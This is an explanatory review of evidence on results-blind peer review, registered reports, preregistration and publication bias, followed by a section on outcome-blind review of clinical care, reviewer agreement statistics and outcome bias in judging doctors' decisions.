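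Self-selection also complicates the larger comparisons of published registered reports with ordinary articles, but *BMC Psychology*'s plan to assign volunteers at random would have dealt with it. The difficulty would have been finding enough papers. One null result among three papers, as in the political science special issue, is statistically compatible with a long-run share of anything from about 1 to 91 percent. In a 2010 analysis cited by Button and colleagues, over 92 percent of papers in psychology and psychiatry supported their hypotheses. Suppose that results-blind review raised the share of other findings from 8 to 20 percent, which would be a large change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a trial would need roughly this many accepted papers in each group:

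n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.12² ≈ 127

With 28 percent of authors volunteering, *BMC Psychology* would have needed about 900 submissions, even if it had accepted every volunteer's paper.

A trial like that would still miss part of the problem, because it could include only submitted papers. Button and colleagues describe a study by Franco and others of 221 social science projects, in which researchers were much more likely to write up strong results than null ones. Of the 26 authors who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 said they saw little chance of publishing it. Results-blind review might lead such researchers to write up their null results, but a trial could test this only by offering it to some researchers and not others before they decided whether to write the paper.

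## Do registered reports change what is published, and is the work better?

Registered reports contain far more null findings than ordinary articles, and researchers who compared the two rated the registered reports as more rigorous. But authors choose whether to use the format, so neither difference proves that it works. The strongest evidence comes from experiments on ordinary peer review, in which referees judged the same study more harshly when the experimenters changed its results.

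### Same method, different results

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to 75 referees from a behaviourist psychology journal. It described an invented experiment on whether children who win prizes for solving puzzles lose interest in them once the prizes stop. Critics of behaviourism thought they would, and behaviourists denied it. One group saw a graph that supported the behaviourists. Another saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that it supported the critics. A third group received only the introduction and method, and Mahoney told them the editor would assess the results later.

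These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6:

| | Results supported behaviourism | Results contradicted it | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

On the last line, 4 means acceptance with minor revisions and 2 means acceptance with major revisions. Referees who saw no results were about as generous as those who saw results they liked, perhaps partly because they knew someone else would check the rest. Two other groups saw ambiguous results and gave the lowest recommendations.

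A typing error provided a further test. The manuscript said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who saw welcome results noticed the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome ones. Of the 14 who saw no results, 5 noticed it, but they had not seen the results table, which included 12 children and so gave the other referees an extra clue.

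The groups were small, and Mahoney's referees favoured results that agreed with their own theory, which isn't quite the same as favouring positive results. They also barely agreed with one another about the method. Agreement between their ratings was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though they had expected 0.69. Hiding the results would have removed one source of arbitrary judgments but left others.

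EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from an association of science editors, describes a larger experiment by Emerson and colleagues at two orthopaedic journals. They wrote two versions of a fake clinical trial report, one with a positive finding and one with no difference between the treatments, and 210 referees each reviewed one version. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3 percent recommended publication, compared with 80.0 percent of those who read the other. The methods sections were identical, but referees gave them an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other. Emerson and colleagues had also planted errors in the manuscript, and referees found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other.

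At one of the two journals the gap was wider, with 98 percent recommending the positive version and 71 percent the other, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. The referees knew they might receive a test manuscript at some point during the year, which may have made them more wary.

A third experiment found a smaller effect. Elson, Huff and Utz put a fake abstract among the real submissions to a psychology conference they were organising in 2015. The 127 reviewers rated it about one point higher out of ten when its result was statistically significant, probably too little to change which abstracts the conference accepted. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, points out that a 300-word abstract gives reviewers little besides the result to judge. But these reviewers came from a group unusually aware of publication bias.

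Fake manuscripts isolate the effect of a study's result, but they don't show how much the result matters among real submissions, where editors make the final decision. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* reports on manuscripts submitted to the medical journal *JAMA*. After the researchers adjusted for study quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive findings as for negative ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. This interval is compatible both with no bias and with nearly double the odds for positive findings.

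### What economists expect to happen to null results

Even a small bias among referees against null findings could keep many of them out of print if researchers expect a large bias and don't submit them. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) asked 480 economists at leading departments to read descriptions of four imaginary studies and estimate how likely each was to be published in a particular journal. In one study, professors offered $8,000 to half of a group of 1,188 school leavers from disadvantaged households and then counted how many completed a degree. Some economists read that the money raised the completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, and others read that the increase was 1.1 points.

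Only the first estimate was statistically significant, but the two were equally precise. Each had a standard error of 2.9 points, so it was uncertain by about 5.7 points in either direction. Across all the descriptions, the economists put the chance of publication at about 43 percent for null results and 57 percent for significant ones, a difference of 14.1 percentage points. They also rated the null studies 0.37 standard deviations lower for quality and 0.33 lower for importance. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did.

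Chopra and colleagues tested whether null results are penalised because many of them surprise nobody, which would be a reasonable ground for journals that want to change people's minds. They added expert forecasts to some of the descriptions. The penalty grew by 6.3 points when experts had predicted a large effect, though it should have shrunk, because a null result is then surprising. It stayed the same when experts had predicted a null result.

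Part of the explanation may be that researchers mistake null results for imprecise ones. In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers rated null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise than significant ones, although the standard errors were the same. Referees who make this mistake will believe they are criticising a weak study when they are reacting to its result.

Only 3.4 percent of the economists whom Chopra and colleagues invited took part, and the main question was about what journals would do, not what the economists would decide as referees. But a researcher with a null result has to make the same guess about journals before deciding whether to write it up, and in-principle acceptance removes the need to guess.

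### How many findings are positive?

If results sway referees and discourage authors, registered reports should contain more null findings than ordinary articles, because the format protects against both. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) checked this in psychology in *An Excess of Positive Results* by looking at the first hypothesis in each paper. The results supported it in 44 percent of 71 registered reports and 96 percent of 152 ordinary articles.

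The ordinary articles came from a search for papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis", and most were from different journals than the registered reports. Journals that offer registered reports may be stricter in other ways too. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) therefore matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and around the same time. O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis, in case ordinary articles tend to present their successful ones first. On average, the results at least partly supported 46 percent of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78 percent of those in an ordinary article.

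The gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but still large. In both projects, the people judging whether the results supported a hypothesis knew which kind of article they were reading. Their expectations may have influenced some borderline cases, but are unlikely to have produced a gap of 32 percentage points.

*Registered reports in psychology across scholarly citations and public dissemination* (2025) compares 119 registered reports from 33 journals, each with an ordinary article on a similar topic from the same journal and period. The registered reports again showed less bias against null findings, and their authors were more open about methods and data.

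### Could authors' choices explain the gap?

Researchers choose whether to write a registered report. Those with a risky hypothesis have more reason to want a guarantee of publication, and so do those repeating someone else's experiment because they doubt the original finding. If registered reports test hypotheses that are less likely to be true, they will contain more null findings even if the format doesn't reduce bias.

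A little arithmetic shows how far this explanation can go. Suppose that a share *t* of the hypotheses in a field are true, that studies detect a true effect with probability *p*, and that they raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no effect. If researchers report every result honestly, the share of positive findings will be

*t* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

For studies with a 90 percent chance of detecting a true effect, this gives 44 percent positive findings when about 46 percent of the hypotheses are true, which is believable for registered reports. But no value of *t* gives the 96 percent that Scheel and colleagues found in ordinary articles. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 90 percent of the findings would be positive, or 80 percent with the more usual 80 percent chance of detection. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, make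 the same point about sports science, where an earlier study had found that over 80 percent of papers supported their hypotheses.

So if ordinary studies have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, at least 16 of the 52 percentage points between 44 and 96 can't be due to the choice of hypotheses. If the chance is only 50 percent, which may be closer to the truth in psychology, at least 46 points need another explanation, such as publication bias, p-hacking or hypotheses written after researchers saw the data. Those 46 points are evidence of a problem in ordinary articles, but they don't directly prove that registered reports solve it.

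Replications explain little of the gap. According to O'Mahony, only about 50 percent of the findings in Scheel and colleagues' registered reports were positive even without the replications.

Parapsychology offers an unusual check, because there is good reason to think that all of its hypotheses are false. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reports results from the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which had an early version of registered reports. In those reports, 8.4 percent of the findings were significant, compared with 28.4 percent in the journal's other articles. If nobody has psychic powers, about 5 percent of the findings should be significant by chance, and the registered reports can't have tested hypotheses that were any less likely to be true. The difference must then come from how researchers ran, analysed or reported their studies. But perhaps the more careful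 researchers chose the format, and would have found few significant results without it.

None of these comparisons shows that registered reports increase the total number of null findings in print, because some authors might have published the same findings elsewhere without the format. To find out, someone would have to follow similar studies from the planning stage, including those that never became articles.

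### Is the work better?

A journal could publish more null findings simply by accepting weaker studies, so the quality of registered reports matters as much as their results.

The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which Soderberg, Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary articles. About half of the ordinary articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest came from the same journals and covered similar topics. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind, in random order.

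The reviewers rated each paper in three stages. First they read the introduction and method of its last study and rated the study on eight criteria, including the rigour of the method and the importance of the question. Then they read the results and discussion and rated it on seven more, such as the quality of the analysis and how much the reviewers had learned. Finally they read the title and abstract and gave four overall ratings. They gave the first eight ratings before seeing that study's results, so a preference for positive results couldn't easily have affected them.

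Registered reports had the higher average rating on all 19 criteria. The advantage was substantial for the rigour of the method and analysis and for the overall quality of the paper, but slight for the novelty of the question, where the true difference could be in either direction. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes the ratings for novelty and creativity as no different. This should somewhat reassure the political scientists who feared that results-blind review would favour dull research, although a sample of 29 papers is too small to rule out a modest loss of originality.

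The better ratings are consistent with referees improving studies before they begin. But several of the researchers worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports, so an independent replication would be useful. Comparing papers by the same lead author helps to separate the effect of the format from that of the researcher, but not completely, because a researcher might use a registered report for the project with the most funding or the one that is easiest to plan in detail. Soderberg and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and would like to see a randomised trial.

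In a comparison of 12 registered reports with 12 preregistered articles, O'Mahony found signs that researchers had changed their hypotheses after seeing the results, but only in the preregistered articles. In the larger sample, however, hypotheses were no easier to identify in registered reports than in ordinary articles, which is surprising because referees are supposed to insist on precise predictions. O'Mahony suggests that ordinary articles may look clearer than they should, because a hypothesis is easy to state precisely once the result is known.

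Citations are a poor measure of quality, but authors care about them. In the comparison of 119 pairs, registered reports received slightly fewer citations, even after the researchers allowed for null findings, openness and the authors' standing. The two kinds of article received similar attention overall from news outlets and social media. O'Mahony found few differences in citations. Any loss of citations is probably small, but a young researcher deciding whether to use the format might reasonably want to know about it.

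### Is it the promise to publish that matters?

Preregistration takes much less work than a registered report, so it would be useful to know whether a dated plan is enough without the review and the promise to publish.

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no preregistration. They left out registered reports, which earlier comparisons had often mixed in with other preregistered work. They expected fewer positive findings in the preregistered studies, but the share was around 68 percent in both groups. The effects weren't smaller either. Preregistered studies did have larger samples, with an average of about 960 participants against 537, according to the same team's *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*.

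One possible reason is that researchers often don't keep to their plans. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues looked up the original plans for 134 preregistered papers that contained a hypothesis. In 93 of them (69 percent), the plan had either no hypothesis or a different one. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 46 percent of the preregistered papers and 57 percent of those that weren't preregistered. Bennett and colleagues call this difference negligible, but the results clearly failed to support the hypothesis in 28 percent of the preregistered papers, compared with 15 percent of the others.

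Reviewing a study's plan doesn't guarantee that the researchers will follow it. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Clayson and colleagues examined 92 published studies of electrical activity in the brain, some of them preregistered and some registered reports. Only 15 fully matched their plans. Clayson thinks the mismatches come from busy researchers failing to report small changes, rather than from fraud.

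Studies with reviewed plans can report few supported hypotheses even when no journal has promised to publish them. Wiseman and Watt describe one example, a registry for parapsychology studies that the University of Edinburgh has run since 2012. Its administrators closely review each plan for a confirmatory study and almost always ask for changes. Once they accept a plan, they post it publicly, and the researchers can't withdraw it after testing begins. The results supported only 16 percent of the hypotheses in the registry's studies, compared with 47 percent in other parapsychology papers from the same journals and years.

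| | Someone reviews the plan | Null findings have a guaranteed outlet | Positive findings | Positive findings in comparison studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered reports (Scheel and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | 44% | 96% |
| Registered reports (O’Mahony) | Yes | Yes | 46% | 78% |
| Parapsychology registry (Wiseman and Watt) | Yes | Yes, on the registry | 16% | 47% |
| Preregistered psychology (van den Akker and colleagues) | Not usually | No | 68% | 68% |
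| Preregistered sports science (Bennett and colleagues) | Not usually | No | 46% | 57% |

The percentages measure slightly different things, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Wiseman and Watt conclude that preregistration works when it involves enough scrutiny and openness. That may be right, but their registry also posts results, and they counted those results whether or not a journal had published them. Researchers could therefore report null findings without a journal. Van den Akker and colleagues could count only published papers, so their sample missed any preregistered study that had null findings and didn't get into a journal.

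The gaps are large where researchers had both a close review and a guaranteed outlet, and small where they usually had neither, so the evidence can't separate the effects of the two. It does suggest that filing a plan nobody checks, then submitting the results to journals in the usual way, does little to increase the share of published findings that are null.

### Hiding results from journalists

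Journalists also choose between studies, and they may prefer exciting findings or ones they already believe. *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?* (Tullett, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hiding the results would change their choices. This was a randomised experiment, unlike the comparisons of published articles. The 413 participants were journalists, editors, and journalism faculty and graduate students, about half of them faculty. Each read six short summaries of real psychology studies and rated their interest in reporting on them from 1 to 7. Only half of the participants saw the results.

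Two of the summaries described findings that other researchers had tried to replicate. Participants didn't know how the replications had turned out, but they were more interested in the findings that had been replicated, with an average rating of 4.39 against 3.77 for those that hadn't. Tullett and colleagues had expected the preference to be stronger among participants who couldn't see the results, but it was the same in both groups.

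Another two summaries, one of a registered report and one of an ordinary article, came from the papers that Soderberg and colleagues had used. Participants preferred the registered reports by 4.82 to 4.57, and hiding the results again made no difference. Only 5 of the 18 registered reports had significant results, compared with 15 of the 18 ordinary articles, so null findings don't seem to have put off the participants who could see them. Participants may have preferred the registered reports because the summaries mentioned preregistration and explained what it meant.

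The last two summaries presented evidence for and against a disputed claim. One such claim was that people playing a police officer in a simulation shoot unarmed Black targets more quickly than unarmed white ones. Participants who saw the results preferred the study that agreed with their view by 0.18 points, while those who didn't preferred the other study by 0.11 points. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but neither preference was clearly different from zero.

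An effect of 0.29 points on a seven-point scale is small, and it was the only one of three predicted effects that the experiment found. If hiding the results had no effect, at least one of three independent tests would still be significant about 14 percent of the time. This experiment therefore isn't strong evidence that hiding results reduces confirmation bias among journalists, though it may.

The null results for the other two predictions suggest that these participants recognised stronger research even when they could see what it had found. Hiding results can improve a choice only if seeing them would have distorted it. Working journalists with a deadline might behave differently from journalism professors filling in a survey.

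### Randomised trials of registered revisions

Randomised experiments on reforms of this kind are rare. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a review of attempts to make research more reliable, found only 5 among 105 studies. In June 2026, Rothman's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* still described the evidence on registered reports in psychology as limited, particularly on how authors produce them and referees review them.

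Assigning researchers to write registered reports would be hard, because they would have to agree before starting their studies. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* describes a more practical experiment that begins when a referee of an ordinary paper asks for new data or analyses. The journal then randomly assigns the paper to one of two groups. In one, the authors revise it in the usual way. In the other, they first write a plan for the extra work, and if the editor approves the plan, the journal accepts the paper in principle before anyone knows the results.

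Seven journals took part in a pilot. By the end of May 2025, 141 authors had agreed to participate, and the journals had randomised 24 manuscripts and made final decisions on five of them. The pilot showed that the procedure was workable but was far too small to show whether the policy has any effect. The Center for Open Science is now recruiting journals for a larger phase.

The main outcome is the time from submission to final decision. The trials will also record how often authors report null results and how authors and editors find the process. Because the journals assign papers at random, self-selection couldn't explain a difference in null results. Suppose that 20 percent of papers report a null result from the extra work under ordinary review, and 40 percent do so under the new policy. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the trials would need about this many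 papers in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.20² ≈ 78

That is about 156 papers with final decisions, compared with the five in the pilot.

Even a clear result would apply to only part of what registered reports do. By the time referees ask for more work, they have already seen the paper's main findings, so the policy can't stop them from rejecting a study for null findings. It also can't help authors who never submitted. Because the new policy combines an approved plan with a promise to publish, the trials can't show which one matters. A third group of papers, whose authors had to get a plan approved but received no promise, could separate their effects.

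## How do clinicians rate the quality of care from a patient's record?

Unlike the referees of a registered report, clinicians usually review a patient's care after it has ended, so someone must first remove the outcome from the record.

Reviewers can judge care from a patient's record in two ways. In explicit review, they check the record against fixed criteria, such as whether the doctor measured the patient's oxygen level. In implicit review, an experienced clinician reads the record and decides how good the care was. *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013) states that explicit review suits large audits, while implicit review is probably better at capturing the detail of good and bad care. But clinicians who review records without guidance often disagree, so researchers developed structured implicit review, in which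 a form lists what to rate and the clinician still decides what counts as good care.

RAND, an American research institute, published a form of this kind for care outside hospital as part of an effort to improve reviews of care under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. In *Outpatient Care*, Broder, Oken and colleagues (2002) describe how they drew up a framework from earlier research, revised it with a panel of experts, and turned it into a form that specifies the main aspects of care to judge and the sources of information to consult. The form comes with written instructions, and physicians are meant to attend a training session before using it.

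Suppose a clinic wants to use the RAND form to review the trainee doctor who mistook a blood clot in the lungs for pneumonia. Two days after the consultation, an ambulance took the patient to hospital, where a scan found the clot.

### Choosing the cases

If the clinic reviewed only patients who came to harm, the reviewers would know the result before they opened a file and would have nothing to compare the care with. In *Why Children with Severe Bacterial Infection Die*, Launay, Gras-Le Guen and colleagues (2014) studied 114 French children, 21 of whom died. They looked for six kinds of failing before the children reached intensive care, such as late antibiotics or a delay by parents in seeking help. Two thirds of the children who died had experienced at least one, but so had 48 percent of the survivors.

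*Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* reports a study of 4,000 emergency admissions, chosen at random from 20 English hospital trusts. The researchers decided against reviewing only deaths, partly so that the outcome would not determine which cases they studied.

British hospitals review deaths separately, using structured judgement review. According to the National Mortality Case Record Review Programme's *Using the structured judgement review method* (2016), the reviewer writes explicit comments on the care and scores it, for each phase of the patient's stay and overall. The Royal College of Physicians' *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024) still includes the method for reviews of clinical records. When hospitals use it for deaths, the reviewer knows from the start that the patient died, so the review isn't outcome-blind.

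### Removing the ending

The clinic's reviewer should see only what the trainee could have known when the patient left: the medical history, the consultation notes and any test results that had come back. Someone has to remove the ambulance record, the scan, the hospital's discharge summary and the final diagnosis, because knowing about the clot could cause hindsight bias. They also have to check the older pages, since a clerk may have added "pulmonary embolism" to the list of illnesses at the front of the file, but some clues can remain even after this check.

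Launay and colleagues used a fixed template to rebuild each child's history as a series of dated and timed medical observations, without the final diagnosis or the outcome. Two paediatricians who had not treated any of the children then independently judged the early care. The method depends on good notes. Launay and colleagues excluded five children whose files were too incomplete, and some remaining files lacked vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. The paediatricians could criticise a doctor for misinterpreting a vital sign only if it was in the notes, so doctors who recorded less were harder to fault.

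In the study of emergency admissions, hospital staff copied the records, and the researchers removed readmissions and everything after the first seven days. Reviewers therefore couldn't see how longer stays ended, but they could still see whether a patient died in the first week. The staff also masked each patient's name, address, postcode and age, although age can affect which treatment is appropriate. Each trust received £600 for copying and masking 200 records.

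The *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the Danish Palliative Care Trial (DanPaCT)* describes how students would go through patients' records and delete every paragraph that might reveal who had received specialist palliative care, for example by saying that the patient was happy with the palliative care team. The aim was to hide the treatment, but a clinic could remove signs of the outcome in the same way.

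A case discussed by AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, shows why hiding the outcome from reviewers can be worthwhile. Doctors had missed a dissecting aneurysm, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. One expert blamed this partly on their failure to notice a small calcium deposit on a chest X-ray, but the deposit was so faint that the published image had to be magnified. According to a commentary on the case, the miss would count as an error only if trained observers who didn't know the outcome would have seen the deposit and made the diagnosis earlier.

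### Rating the care

Once the record is ready, the reviewer rates the parts of the care before giving an overall rating. In *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, which tested a form for children's emergency care, reviewers rated how well the doctor gathered information, reached a diagnosis, planned the treatment, and arranged what would happen next. The trainee in the clinic might rate well on gathering information and badly on diagnosis. The treatment is harder to rate, because antibiotics were a reasonable choice for pneumonia but useless against a clot. Reviewers might disagree about whether the trainee deserves credit for a treatment that suited the mistaken diagnosis.

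Hutchinson and colleagues divided care by time instead. They asked 40 doctors to review the records of 1,566 patients with chronic lung disease or heart failure at 20 English hospitals. After a day of training, the doctors rated each patient's admission, initial management and later management separately, then the care overall, on a scale from 1 (a serious shortcoming that harmed the patient or could have done so) to 6 (excellent care). They also had to justify each score in writing. One criticised a "pitiful dose" of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. A hospital can learn what to change from a comment like that, but not from a score alone.

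A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can judge whether a mistake was dangerous, but not whether it did harm. Some projects need both judgments. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, the plan for the study of emergency admissions, required reviewers to rate the care, list any errors and say whether those errors had harmed the patient. For an outcome-blind review, the clinic would have to collect the ratings of care first and ask about harm only after reviewers had seen the rest of the record.

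Asking reviewers precise questions may also reduce outcome bias. *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions*, trade guidance from the Credentialing Resource Center, recommends asking, for example, whether a doctor should have corrected a patient's potassium level immediately instead of four hours later. It says such questions draw attention to the care and away from the outcome, but offers no experiment to support this. Reviewers can also infer from such a question that something went wrong, since nobody would ask about a four-hour delay without a reason.

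### How closely do reviewers agree?

Even when reviewers don't know the patient's outcome, their ratings are of little use if they depend mostly on who reviewed the record. Researchers test this by having several reviewers rate the same records and measuring inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently the reviewers distinguish better care from worse.

Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading. Suppose that two reviewers read the same 100 records and each finds the care inadequate in 20 of them. They agree on 10 of the inadequate cases and 70 of the adequate ones, or 80 percent of the total. But if each had picked 20 records at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 percent:

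0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. When reviewers score records on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the records, rather than from differences between reviewers or from chance.

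There is no agreed standard for either number. According to *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training*, researchers often call 0.7 or more good, and peer review often scores lower. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites a meta-analysis by Goldman with an average kappa of 0.31 and a review by Lilford and colleagues with kappas from 0.32 to 0.70.

Reviewers agree more when they have clear guidelines. The two French paediatricians had national and international guidelines for treating severe infections, which made their task more like explicit review. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 for the timing of intravenous fluids and 0.78 for the timing of antibiotics, but only 0.40 for whether parents had waited too long to seek help.

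*Profiling quality of care* (2004) reports a similar pattern with a structured implicit review form. Twelve reviewers did 496 reviews of 70 patients' records from clinics and hospitals for American veterans. The reliability of a single review was 0.46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, where there is strong evidence about the best treatment. For chronic lung disease and a group of short-term illnesses, it was between 0.16 and 0.26. Reliability was higher for diabetes because the reviewers found larger differences in quality between patients, not because their ratings were less erratic.

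Earlier in their project, Hutchinson and colleagues found a reliability of 0.52 when two or three physicians separately reviewed the same hospital records.

Cases like the trainee's are particularly difficult to judge. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) describes 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians, who looked for injuries caused at least partly by medical care in records from 51 New York hospitals. Both physicians found such an injury in 10 percent of cases, but in 12.9 percent they disagreed completely about whether there was one. They agreed most about infected wounds and least about failures to diagnose or treat. Even after the researchers adjusted for differences in the cases, one physician found at least slight evidence of an injury in 9.9 percent of records and another in 43.7 percent. A doctor's chance of being criticized could therefore depend heavily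 on who reviewed the record.

Weingart, Davis and colleagues (2002) compared explicit review by nurses with implicit review by physicians, using the records of 1,025 older patients. The two groups' agreement on whether there was a problem with the quality of care was no better than chance for surgical patients (kappa 0.00) and only slightly better for medical patients (kappa 0.13). They were applying different standards, so the low agreement doesn't prove that either group was careless. When physicians disagreed with the nurses, they often said that a problem was unavoidable or a small lapse in otherwise satisfactory care. Sometimes they said that it had done no harm, which a reviewer could only judge by seeing the outcome.

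Reviewers find it easier to agree about patients' outcomes than about the quality of their care, which is a problem for outcome-blind review. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), doctors and nurse practitioners reviewed the records of 313 frail older adults. Five outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, but no measure of how well staff had treated the patients did. The researchers recommended putting more emphasis on outcomes. That would make the ratings more consistent, but a single outcome is still weak evidence about a doctor's decision.

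In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a large English study, reviewers' ratings were only moderately reliable even though the reviewers had training, a standard form and access to expert advice. But *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026) still calls record review the gold standard for research on medical harm, despite the arrival of computerised surveillance and AI.

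### Combining several reviewers

One remedy is to have reviewers talk to each other. In a review of deaths in one British city during the COVID-19 pandemic, panel members scored each case separately and then met to agree on a score (*Consequences of the emergency response to COVID-19*).

An experiment with 13 physicians suggests that such meetings improve reliability less than they seem to. The physicians reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients with dangerous laboratory results, such as very low potassium. They rated each record alone, discussed it in pairs and then rated it again. The reliability of their ratings of overall quality rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between physicians from different pairs. Discussion brought the two members of a pair closer together, but another pair might well have reached a different opinion of the same record.

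Averaging independent ratings works better, because one reviewer's harshness tends to offset another's leniency. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* ratings:

*R* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For diabetes and high blood pressure, where a single rating had a reliability of 0.46, three reviewers would be enough to pass 0.7:

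3 × 0.46 / (1 + 2 × 0.46) ≈ 0.72

For the other conditions, it would take many more:

| Reviewers per record | Single rating 0.46 | Single rating 0.26 | Single rating 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 13 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Few clinics could find 13 physicians to review one consultation. A comparison between hospitals needs fewer reviewers per record because it can average over many patients, but it still matters who reviews each hospital's records. In Hutchinson and colleagues' project, doctors reviewed records from their own hospitals, so a hospital with two strict reviewers could look worse than it was. In the study of emergency admissions, the plan was for each of the 80 reviewers to read three records from every trust, so a strict reviewer would lower every trust's scores by about the same amount.

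The formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If they all know the outcome and it influences them in the same direction, averaging won't remove the bias, and their reliability may even improve. Suppose that the quality of care accounts for 16 of every 100 units of variation in reviewers' scores, and that differences between reviewers and chance account for the other 84. The reliability is 0.16. Now suppose that the reviewers learn how each case ended and all mark down the bad endings, which adds 20 units of variation unrelated to the quality of care. The reliability nearly doubles:

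(16 + 20) / (100 + 20) = 0.30

The reviewers agree more with each other, but their scores now measure the quality of care slightly less accurately. Even the average score from a thousand such reviewers would depend more on how the patients fared than on how well their doctors treated them.

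## Do reviewers judge care differently when they know what happened to the patient?

Yes, when experimenters change only the outcome of a case, most groups of reviewers rate the same care lower if the patient came to serious harm, particularly when the care was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. There is much less evidence about whether hiding the outcome would make hospitals' reviews more accurate.

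### One anaesthetic, two endings

In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying closed malpractice claims to find out what goes wrong in anaesthesia. Anaesthetists judged whether the care in each claim had been appropriate, so the project's leaders needed to know whether the severity of the injury affected the reviewers' judgments.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested this with 21 of the project's cases, all of which had ended in injury. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the injury's duration, making temporary injuries permanent and permanent ones temporary. According to AHRQ PSNet, the cases covered eight recognised types of anaesthetic complication.

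The reviewers were 112 practising anaesthetists who didn't know what the experiment was about. No reviewer saw both versions of a case, according to a talk by Cheney reported in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992). The reviewers worked alone, without fixed criteria, and rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

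Making a temporary injury permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making a permanent injury temporary raised it by 28 points. Changing the cases in both directions mattered because an invented ending might seem less convincing than a real one. If reviewers had simply marked down cases that read oddly, ratings would have fallen both times.

The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs, but the outcome may have influenced some ratings in the other six too. If 56 anaesthetists read each version and about half of them approved of the care, only a gap of about 19 percentage points or more would have been significant:

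1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 56) ≈ 0.19

Cheney's talk described another study from the same project, in which pairs of anaesthetists independently reviewed the same claim files. They agreed only slightly about the care of patients with temporary injuries, but fairly well when the injury was permanent. Cooper notes that the better agreement could be because reviewers were more likely to fault care that ended in permanent injury. If so, a shared bias made the reviews look more reliable. Cheney thought the disagreement exposed a weakness in the US legal system, which depends heavily on individual expert witnesses.

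### Good endings flatter the care

Everyone in Caplan and colleagues' experiment read about an injury, so the experiment can't show how reviewers would have rated the care without knowing the outcome. *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (2011) describes an experiment in which 587 emergency physicians rated the care in six invented cases, written to range in quality. Some physicians read the cases without endings, and the others read a mixture of good and bad endings.

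A good outcome raised ratings more than a bad outcome lowered them. When care was of middling quality, the outcome shifted ratings by about one point on a five-point scale, for example from average to good. The shift was smaller when care was clearly good or clearly bad. The researchers found no sign that a few physicians caused most of the bias, so a hospital probably couldn't fix this by replacing its most biased reviewers.

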